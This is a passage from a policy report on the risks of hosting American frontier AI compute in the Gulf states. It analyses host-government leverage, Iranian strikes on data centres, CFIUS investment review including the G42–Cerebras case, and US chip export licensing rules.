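A host country can gain leverage by controlling a site, without copying a model or taking a chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts of compute to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a country could do real harm by taking even a few per cent of the world's compute offline. According to the Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Gulf governments understand this and hope that supplying both energy and compute will give them new bargaining power.

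The UAE has the means to switch off a data centre, because its officials could tell state-owned power companies to cut the supply. Officials can already tell those companies to put AI sites first, which helps to explain why a typical large project there takes about 22 months to build, compared with 24 in the United States.

A shutdown would be expensive for both sides. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that 100 megawatts of modern chips bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a gigawatt would bring in nearly $2 billion a month. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, it would bear much of the loss. OpenAI would have to turn customers away or slow its research. Unless it could rent a replacement, it would need about two years to build one in America. Other American companies would also hesitate to move into the campus.

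A full shutdown would do the host so much harm that smaller forms of pressure are more likely. Officials could delay permits for the next building, raise the price of power or ask for more of the chips to serve Emirati users. A lab that had spent two years building there might make large concessions before it decided to leave.

How much pressure a lab would face depends on the share of its own compute that is in the Gulf, which can be far higher than the Gulf's share of the world's compute. xAI's Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts. If xAI had only that site and the 500-megawatt Saudi one, 29% of its capacity would be in Saudi Arabia, slightly more than the 25% in Aschenbrenner's example. The true figure should be lower, because xAI has another data centre in Memphis and will probably build more. OpenAI looks less exposed, because one of its planned sites in Texas is twice the size of Stargate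 UAE and should be complete by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

The labs and Washington can make threats too. OpenAI could stop supplying new models to the UAE at once, and the Commerce Department could refuse to license more chips. These threats become stronger as Emirati ministries and companies come to rely on American AI for their daily work.

Hosting data centres may also give the Gulf states influence over Washington. Powers argues that Gulf rulers invest in American technology partly because they expect the United States to help them stay in power. Valuable American machines in Abu Dhabi would give the United States another reason to defend the emirate. The Gulf states would have this influence whoever owned OpenAI, and they might have more if the US government owned the lab, because it would then have its own machines to protect.

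### What the war with Iran did

So far, Iranian attacks have done more harm to data centres in the Gulf than betrayal by any host government. The war with Iran began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes. Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbours that hosted American forces, and on 1 March its drones hit Amazon data centres in the region. Amazon said that two in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

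Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers who had spread their systems over two zones could still have lost both. Banking and payments were among the services that failed, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

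In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. The location was not publicly known before the war.

The UAE responded by reconsidering the campus's design, and by September it was likely to replace most of the single 26-square-kilometre site with a network of data centres around the country, Reuters reported. Officials were considering building some of these underground, and possibly putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The new design also included missile and drone interceptors and equipment to jam drones. The first phase, near the air base, would go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said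 that work was "progressing as planned" and that the company reviewed the details continuously.

Saudi Arabia has shown no public sign of slowing down either. HUMAIN said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule, and it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for its data centres, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

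Building in the Gulf has become more expensive, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance there rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. Before the war, the UAE ranked first among ten countries as a place to build in their financial model. In a rough scenario with a six-month delay and higher building and insurance costs, the UAE's returns fell to 1.7% below America's. In a second, with a year's delay and larger cost increases, they fell to 7.8% below, and the UAE dropped to sixth place. Insurance in that scenario would cost 1% of the capital investment each year, or about $300 million for the $30 billion Stargate UAE.

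Spreading the campus out would also mean that an attacker had to hit more sites to do the same damage. A host that seized the chips would find it harder to use them together for one training run, which works best when the chips are close to each other. But every extra site that held a frontier model would need its own trusted staff and protection against copying, and American inspectors would find it difficult to watch a bunker inside a mountain.

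Even if the UAE kept every promise it has made to Washington, an Iranian missile could destroy OpenAI's machines there. Putting OpenAI under state control would not make the buildings any safer, and Iran might see a data centre that belonged to the US government as a more attractive target. Air defences reduce the risk, and so does keeping enough spare computing capacity elsewhere to carry on without the Gulf data centres.

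## What foreign-investment review can and cannot do

American law treats a lab's foreign shareholders and its foreign data centres separately. Export licences govern the chips that go to Abu Dhabi, while CFIUS reviews Emirati investment in American companies. Congress gave CFIUS its powers in section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law Ackerman would use to direct the AI companies.

CFIUS has nine permanent members. The Treasury chairs it, and the others are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The committee therefore includes officials responsible for attracting investment and for counterintelligence, who have to agree on each case or send it to the president.

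### How a case runs

Most filings are voluntary, and companies file because clearance protects them. Once CFIUS has approved a deal, it normally cannot reopen the case unless the companies misled officials or broke a condition. If a buyer doesn't file, CFIUS can call in the deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out.

The annual report that CFIUS sent to Congress for 2025 sets out the procedure:

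1. The investor and the American company submit either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice.
2. After a notice, the members have 45 days to review the deal. They consider whether the investor might do harm, what weakness in the company it could exploit and how serious the result would be.
3. If doubts remain, they can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
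4. CFIUS clears the deal, agrees conditions with the companies or refers the case to the president.
5. The president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. He can suspend or prohibit the deal, or make the investor sell what it has already bought.

A full case can last 120 days, and often lasts longer because companies withdraw a notice and file again to gain time. They withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those. Lapses in government funding also paused the review deadlines for a total of more than 120 days that year.

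CFIUS can set conditions on a deal that keep a foreign investor away from technical information, restrict its contact with staff, require a security officer or director whom the government approves, and keep certain facilities in the United States. It can also require the investor to get permission before buying more shares. CFIUS adopted conditions of some kind for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12%. Companies abandoned seven deals, some of them among those 25, because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the companies would not accept the ones it proposed.

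Someone has to check that companies keep the promises they make to CFIUS. The law firm Wiley's analysis, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), found that CFIUS cut its compliance site visits by nearly half in 2025 and disclosed no civil penalties. CFIUS also ended 23 agreements and signed 15. Agreements can end for good reasons, such as the foreign owner selling its stake, but fewer visits make it harder to catch a company that breaks its agreement. President Trump did use the strongest power twice that year, and one of his orders made Suirui, a Chinese buyer, sell the American company Jupiter Systems.

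### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS may act only on deals that fit a category in its regulations (31 CFR part 800). The broadest category is foreign control, meaning the power to decide important company matters such as selling its main assets, closing its research sites, signing major contracts or appointing senior managers.

No fixed percentage of shares amounts to control. In the examples in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, a federal regulation, a foreign company with 7% of a business's votes has control if it can also terminate the business's significant contracts. So does one with 9% and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. But a company with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for small shareholders. CFIUS also considers whether several investors act together or belong to the same government, so Abu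 Dhabi could not easily escape review by splitting a controlling stake between MGX and Mubadala.

Rules that the Treasury Department issued in 2020 added smaller "covered investments" in sensitive businesses. The text on the legal reference site FindLaw lists three rights, any one of which is enough:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone to the board
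- involvement in certain major decisions, other than by voting shares.

There is no minimum stake. A business counts as sensitive if it develops critical technologies, runs certain infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. A frontier lab very probably qualifies through its data, since millions of people tell chatbots about their health. It is less clear whether a model is a critical technology. That category largely follows the export control lists, and the Trump administration scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

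Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, investors generally must file at least 30 days before closing if the company would need an American licence to export its critical technology to them. They must also file if a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business, according to eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*.

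That 25% threshold is far too high for the Gulf funds to reach. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so a fund would need about half of all the ordinary shares to hold 25% of the votes. Those shares could have cost more than $400 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading.

### Two ways to buy 2% of a lab

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government buys 2% of a frontier lab. In one version of the deal, it gets only ordinary shares. In the other, it can also send an observer to board meetings.

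| Test | 2%, no special rights | 2% with an observer seat |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fund control the lab? | No | No, because an observer has no vote |
| Is it a covered investment? | No | Yes |
| Must it file as a state-backed investor? | No, 2% is below 25% | No, 2% is below 25% |
| Must it file because of critical technology? | No | Only if the lab's technology would need an export licence |
| Can CFIUS call the deal in? | No | Yes, with no time limit |

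CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the stake held by the fund with no special rights, even if the committee distrusts the fund's owner. Officials could ask the companies for proof that no side agreement exists, but if none does, they could not impose conditions or force a sale. This would change if the lab later began giving the fund private technical briefings, because new rights can turn an existing shareholding into a covered investment.

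With the observer seat, the case closely resembles an example that the regulations classify as a covered investment, in which a foreign company buys 4% of a technology business and may observe its board meetings. The fund would probably not have to file, but a cautious lab would file anyway to avoid an inquiry years later.

Officials would then study what the observer could learn. Board papers at a lab might describe weaknesses in its security, the schedule for its next model and how well a new training method works. CFIUS could exclude the observer from discussions of these subjects, or insist that the fund give up the seat. If the fund gave up the seat before closing and received no other rights, the purchase would become an ordinary 2% shareholding that CFIUS could not review. Investors can thus escape review by dropping the rights that triggered it. This is mostly how the law should work,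 because the lab no longer has to show the fund anything.

### G42 and Cerebras

G42 invested in Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips. Cerebras supplies the labs and does not train frontier models itself, but the review of G42's investment is the best-documented review of Gulf money in American AI.

G42 was a shareholder in Cerebras and provided more than 80% of its revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). G42 agreed to buy another $335 million of shares by April 2025, which would bring its stake to more than 5%, according to *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024). The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS.

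The main worry was that G42's past ties to Huawei would give China a route to advanced AI technology. A large shareholder that was also the main buyer of the chips would be well placed to learn how they worked.

The companies later changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares. They argued that CFIUS had no authority over such shares and, in September 2024, asked to withdraw their notice. Cerebras applied to list on the stock market the same month, before CFIUS had answered. CFIUS was still considering the request in March 2025, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), and the listing planned for October 2024 had not happened.

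The companies' argument was weaker than it sounded. Non-voting shares rule out control through votes, but an investor who holds them can still receive technical information or sit in on board meetings. Some non-voting shares can also convert into voting shares. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock that converts one for one into ordinary voting shares.

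On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. Because CFIUS doesn't publish its reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the non-voting shares alone satisfied officials or the officials also obtained other promises. *American National Security for Sale*, by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, later criticised the clearance, citing G42's relationship with China.

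Clearance did not lead to a quick listing. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately and withdrew its listing application in October 2025. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that by December G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors, though it was still the company's biggest customer. Cerebras applied again in April 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026), and went public in May.

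Nobody has explained publicly why G42 left. The long delay gave both companies a reason to simplify the relationship, but G42 may also have had commercial reasons to leave. Either way, the government got a less worrying arrangement without owning or running Cerebras, the outcome that supporters of screening hope for.

The review did much less about G42's greater leverage as a customer. A customer that provides 80% of a company's revenue can threaten it more seriously than a shareholder with 5%, and G42 remained a customer after it stopped being an investor. Cerebras became less dependent on G42 by finding other buyers, including OpenAI, which signed a contract worth more than $20 billion in January 2026.

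### The record on the labs themselves

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions. The public learned about the Cerebras review because the company disclosed it to potential shareholders. A presidential order against one of the labs' investors would be public, and there has been none. If MGX's small stake in Anthropic carries no special rights, CFIUS may have had nothing to review.

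CFIUS is familiar with Gulf investors. Between 2023 and 2025, it received 61 notices involving buyers from the UAE, compared with 87 from China, 60 from Japan, 10 from Saudi Arabia and 5 from Qatar. The Chinese total includes many repeat filings. When each deal is counted once, the UAE was among the top three investor countries in 2025, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*.

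Foreign-investment review has also forced a Gulf investor out of an AI company. *U.S. Intervenes in Saudi-Backed AI Startup Deal Over Security* (Ronik, 2023) reports that the Biden administration made a venture fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its stake in Rain Neuromorphics, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had also backed. Rain was tiny compared with OpenAI, and buying out a fund that holds billions of dollars of a lab's shares would take longer. But the government would have the same legal power if the stake fell within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

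It can be difficult to trace who is behind a fund. In 2023 CFIUS asked several Gulf funds to open their internal books, and they resisted showing full records to a foreign government, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties*. Officials were especially concerned about Abu Dhabi because the same few royals made its decisions on security, foreign policy and investment. CFIUS can withhold clearance from a fund that won't answer, but a fund has very little reason to cooperate unless it needs that clearance.

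### The fast track for known investors

In May 2025 the Treasury announced a Known Investor Program to speed up reviews for investors from allied and partner countries. Investors would submit detailed information about themselves in advance, so that officials would not start from nothing with each deal. The Treasury began with a pilot and asked for public comments on the full programme in February 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the programme was still a pilot in September and that officials expected to launch the full version in early 2027.

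The proposed entry conditions do not limit the programme to a fixed list of countries. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, an investor would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and few ties to adversary countries through its owners, managers, staff or suppliers. Emirati funds have dealt with CFIUS many times, but they would have difficulty meeting the last condition because Abu Dhabi also invests in China.

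Supporters can argue that the programme will give officials more information, because applicants have to disclose more than in a normal filing. Handling familiar investors faster would also leave staff more time for difficult cases, which would help a committee that lost months of 2025 to funding lapses.

The Senate Banking Democrats object that the UAE had long lobbied for faster approval, and present the pilot as one of several favours to a government with financial ties to the president's family. Even without favouritism, another party can gain access through a trusted investor. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a German company that wanted to buy another German company with operations in America. CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer.

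The programme would speed up CFIUS's handling of cases without changing the committee's legal powers. But officials could rely on old answers after the facts have changed. For example, a file that recorded only G42's sale of its ByteDance shares would have been misleading, because Sheikh Tahnoon kept control of them. Requiring known investors to report such changes, and expelling those that don't, would reduce this risk. HSF Kramer considers the programme's practical benefits uncertain. A fund that buys 2% of a lab and gets no special rights would not need a fast track.

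### What escapes review

CFIUS reviews investments, so it has no authority over ordinary sales. OpenAI can sell a national version of ChatGPT to a Gulf government without asking CFIUS, even if OpenAI comes to depend on the revenue. The definition of control does include contracts that let a foreigner decide a company's important matters, but a contract to buy chips or AI services does not normally give the buyer that power.

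Data centres abroad are also mostly outside CFIUS's reach. When OpenAI rents machines from G42 in Abu Dhabi, no foreigner acquires part of an American business. CFIUS could make a lab keep certain facilities in the United States, but only as a condition of a foreign investment it has the power to review, and only to address a risk created by that investment. It could not cancel an unrelated Emirati project because a Qatari fund had requested an observer seat.

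Loans are a less obvious gap. Under the rule as FindLaw reproduces it, CFIUS cannot review a foreign loan to an American company on the basis of the loan alone, even if the lender takes a claim on the company's assets as security. CFIUS will normally consider the loan only once a default or similar trouble makes it likely that the lender will gain control or shares with special rights. By then the company may be very short of cash and unable to find another lender. This matters because the AI industry borrows heavily to build data centres. A loan that gave the lender a board seat from the start would be easier for CFIUS to catch.

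Passive stakes escape CFIUS review because its tests are based on the investor's rights. A foreign investor may hold up to 10% of the votes without raising the question of control, as long as its only purpose is passive investment. An investor with the right to appoint a director loses that exemption, according to an example on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. But the soft power Amodei described in his 2025 memo requires no such right, and CFIUS has no test for it.

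Foreign governments can also invest in a lab indirectly. If a Gulf state's fund puts money into an American venture fund that buys part of a lab, the Gulf fund's share is not a covered investment unless the Gulf fund gains technical information, board rights or a say in the lab's decisions. The Gulf fund can sit on the venture fund's advisory board without changing this, as long as the board does not control the investments. The lab may not know which governments have put money into its investors.

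Clearing a deal also limits what CFIUS can do later. It might approve an observer seat at a small research company that, five years later, has the most powerful model in the world. Officials could not normally reopen the case on the grounds that the lab had become more important, only if someone had lied or broken a condition. Otherwise, they would have to rely on safeguards written into the original approval or wait for the investor to seek more rights.

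Congress could close several of these gaps without taking over a lab. It could make every state-owned investor report stakes above 1% in a frontier lab, count large loans as investments, or let CFIUS reopen old cases when a company reaches a certain level of capability. The committee would have more filings to review, and some investors would go elsewhere. The gaps are therefore a good argument for changing the law, but they support state control only if such changes would fail or come too late.

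### How the Pentagon walls off foreign owners

The Defense Department deals with foreign owners who hold much more than 2%. Some of its contractors belong entirely to foreign companies, yet they build weapons and handle secrets. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms manufacturer, is a well-known example.

A company needs a security clearance before it can do classified work at its own sites. It must disclose foreign shareholders, foreign directors, debts to foreigners and income from foreign customers, which makes the inquiry broader than a CFIUS review. If officials find that a foreign owner could get at secrets or interfere with the work, the company has to accept an arrangement that limits the owner's role:

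- **Security control agreement.** This suits an owner that has a seat on the board but does not effectively control the company. The owner keeps its director, and at least one independent American with a security clearance joins the board.
- **Special security agreement.** The owner may have effective control and still appoints directors, but independent Americans with clearances must outnumber them. The company may need extra approval to see the most sensitive secrets.
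- **Proxy agreement or voting trust.** The owner hands its votes to Americans whom the government has approved. It keeps the profits and a say in a few decisions, such as selling the company, and stays out of daily business.

The company remains private under all of these arrangements, and the government does not choose its products or set its prices. The Pentagon can insist on such terms because it can withhold the clearance the company needs for classified contracts. CFIUS can also demand proxy agreements and voting trusts, even from a lab that does no classified work, if it has the authority to review the foreign investment.

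These rules are evidence that a private company can do strategic work under foreign ownership. If a foreign parent can own all of an arms manufacturer under supervision, a Gulf fund's small shareholding is a poor reason to nationalize a lab. However, Britain is a much closer ally than the UAE, and the Pentagon considers the owner's home government when deciding how strict an arrangement must be.

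The method would also be harder to apply to a lab than to an arms company, which can keep a classified project in a locked building and let its foreign parent see the rest of the business. A lab's model weights and training methods are most of what it has, so it would have to close off nearly everything. This is manageable when the foreign party is a shareholder with no need for access, but it would not help with a partner that owns the building where the model runs.

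## What export licences can and cannot do

CFIUS has no authority over a contract under which OpenAI rents machines in Abu Dhabi. But the machines need American chips, and the US government controls who may have them through export licences issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

### How a chip licence works

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

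TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a performance score of 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800 for data centre chips and also cover some slower chips with high performance for their area.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but American law applies because the factories use American tools and software. The controls also apply after a chip's first sale. An owner in Abu Dhabi who wants to send a chip to another country, or sometimes to another user in the UAE, may need a new licence.

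The exporter usually applies for the licence. This can be Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud provider moving its own machines. The application names the buyer, the final users and the destination. BIS passes it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and finally to the president. A lab that rents machines someone else has imported may never apply for a licence.

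BIS can attach conditions to a licence. In January 2026, for example, it agreed to consider sales to China of some chips a generation behind the best. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) capped the volume sold to China at half of what American customers bought, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the buyer to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. A licence for a Gulf site can similarly restrict who uses the chips, fix their location, set standards for guards and network security, and require regular reports. Breaking a condition is an offence, and BIS can suspend or revoke the licence.

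The public rarely sees an export licence because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes information from applications confidential unless officials decide that releasing it serves the national interest. Outsiders have to infer the terms from press releases and company statements.

### Microsoft's deal with G42

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for chip exports to the Gulf states, partly because it feared China would buy chips through them. Microsoft therefore needed licences to build in the UAE with G42. Their $1.5 billion deal of April 2024 included security commitments, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, that the companies worked out with both governments.

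The full text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is secret, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described parts of it to Reuters in May 2024. G42 would find out who its customers were and would not let Chinese firms train models with Microsoft's technology. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages from arbitrators in London. The companies had not yet settled how to protect model weights. One idea was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with its own restrictions on who could enter.

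Damages would be a poor remedy for a stolen model, and Microsoft, which had invested $1.5 billion in G42, would be reluctant to sue it. The need for more licences was a stronger deterrent to misuse, because Microsoft would have had trouble getting them if G42 had misused the early shipments. Microsoft says it shipped the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE under Biden-era licences, and that the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s in total processing performance.

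### The diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions with a worldwide system, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, more than 120 countries, including the Gulf states, faced caps, and China and other embargoed countries could not buy at all.

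The basic cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met strict security standards could exceed it. An approved Emirati company could have imported the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s into the UAE by the end of 2027. Approved American cloud companies could keep no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. That limit would have addressed a lab's dependence on a single host country, one of the more serious risks in the Gulf.

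The rule also created the first export control on model weights. It covered only closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Cloud providers had a part in enforcing it. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised them to ask whether a customer meant to export a model it had trained and, if so, to apply for a licence.

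Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, as Trump began his tour of the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps and the control on weights never took effect in practice.

Gayed, who writes for investors and favours deregulation, calls the system central planning and argues that it pushed allied governments towards other suppliers. A cap does not depend on how well a site is guarded. But the cap was published, so officials would have had to change it openly, whereas they can grant generous terms in a secret licence without anyone outside noticing.

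### The Gulf approvals

Trump's agreements of May 2025 did not by themselves get any chips to G42 or HUMAIN, because older rules still required a licence for exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Six months later, Commerce authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each company, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s at the conversion rate used for HUMAIN's first order. The approval covered about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that HUMAIN had said earlier that day it planned to buy, according to Hancock.

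The US government therefore controlled how fast the Gulf projects moved without owning any part of OpenAI, xAI or Nvidia. The diffusion rule would probably have allowed approvals of this size, at least for a company that met its standards, but it would have stopped the plan to send G42 the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

Commerce said that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements and that BIS would monitor them. It did not publish the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether American inspectors may enter the buildings unannounced, how often the companies must account for their chips, or whether any of the terms concern model weights.

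In July 2026 Washington stopped requiring licences from the most important buyers in the UAE. BIS kept the licence requirement for the country as a whole but exempted listed recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). These include Core42, G42's cloud business (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026).

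| Recipient | Licence needed for advanced chips after July 2026? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and Core42, in the UAE | No, but the approval runs out in April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or win an extension |
| OpenAI, Oracle, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple, in the UAE | No |
| MGX, in the UAE | Yes, though BIS intends to review applications favourably |
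| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves them |
| HUMAIN and xAI, in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all exempt, so they can fill Stargate UAE with chips without anyone applying for a licence. BIS's explanation of the rule includes no limit on how many chips they may import and no security standard for the buildings. BIS instead cites the UAE's own export controls and an American export control officer stationed in the country. The UAE joined a group of favoured countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, and Freifeld notes that it is the only member outside the international export control regimes.

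G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that nobody has defined what that would mean. A new headquarters in Texas would change little if Sheikh Tahnoon still chaired G42. The law firm also notes that companies like G42 had built compliance systems to satisfy earlier licences. It expects Washington to use the UAE rule as a template for other partners, which could include Saudi Arabia.

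BIS estimated that the easing, which also covers military and industrial goods, would cut about 50 licence applications a year and save applicants 25 hours and $950 in paperwork. That saving is trivial compared with what officials gave up, because each application had let the Defense, State and Energy Departments ask who was using the last shipment before they agreed to the next. G42's licences had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would now be no room for debate within the administration.

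The US government keeps some power over the approved companies. They must still follow the rules on forbidden uses and users, and BIS can remove a company from the list as quickly as it added it, because export control rules need no public consultation or waiting period. But BIS would first have to notice a problem, and it now receives less information. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also records that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centres, a promise unrelated to security.

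The July rule may also slightly weaken investment review. Morgan Lewis thinks the new exemptions could remove the duty to notify CFIUS of some investments in critical technology. This would apparently apply only to the UAE government itself. G42 does not qualify for the relevant exemption, and the government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations, which seem to include MGX.

### Secret models need no licence of their own

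In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule. On 19 November a regulation formally removed most of the rule, including its control on model weights.

Since then, no rule has specifically required a lab to get a licence before copying its best secret model to a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. General prohibitions still apply, such as the ban on helping certain foreign weapons programmes. BIS could add conditions about models to xAI's chip licence for the Saudi site. It can't do this in the UAE, where neither xAI nor OpenAI needs a chip licence.

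BIS controls exports of chips but not of model weights. For anyone worried about Gulf data centres, this is the largest gap in export licensing, because a host that copies a frontier model does more lasting damage than one that misuses some chips. BIS has the legal power to control weights, since it wrote such a control in 2025 and could write another. A narrower version might cover only closed models above a certain capability going to data centres outside allied countries.

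### The remote-access rule

Most of the November regulation deals with a different problem, the remote use of chips. Suppose a company in Singapore buys Nvidia chips and installs them in Malaysia. An engineer at a company in Shenzhen rents the machines over the internet, sends them data and a training program, and downloads the finished model. The Chinese company has used the chips without any of them entering China.

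BIS stated in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That reading was sensible when cloud customers mostly ran websites, but much less so once they could train a leading AI model on a rented cluster.

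Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new control. A supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. American export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions.

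Compute counts as significant above 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several buildings. The control also applies if an operator imports chips for local users and later turns them over to Chinese users.

Frontier training in 2026 takes hundreds of times as many chips as the threshold allows, but 760 H100s are still useful. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, on a chip closely related to the H100, to train the V3 model it released in December 2024. At that rate, a customer just under the limit could repeat the training run in about five months.

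Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is mainly to withhold further chips, and supporters of licensing rely on the same threat in the Gulf. Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, are exempt.

The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries that BIS considers likely routes to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers have to report the shipments. Gayed describes the whole package as deregulation that favours American cloud companies, while Morrison Foerster emphasises the new burdens. Both descriptions fit, since BIS replaced a worldwide system it had never enforced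 with a narrower one.

The remote-access control applies worldwide, including in the Gulf, though none of the five countries is there. Saudi Arabia also still needs a licence for the chips themselves. G42's exemption does not free it from the remote-access control, because BIS put the control in part 744 of its regulations, which the July rule left in force for the approved Emirati companies. If G42 rented 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese AI company, the arrangement would need a licence.

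The rule protects America's lead over China in computing power, but it does not reduce the risk of theft or seizure by the Gulf governments themselves. Emirati and Saudi users can rent as much compute as they like, and the rule would not cover a host that copied an American model, because copying a model does not involve renting chips to anyone.

### Megaspeed and the slow response

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

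This case involves two different accusations, though people often call it a smuggling case. Shipping controlled chips to China without a licence is a crime. Renting out chips that stay in Malaysia or Indonesia was generally lawful under BIS's old opinions, provided the chips had reached the operator lawfully. Whether they had could depend on who really owned the operator, because a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence to buy them. The November rule includes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable. The courts may have to decide how much of the old business was illegal.

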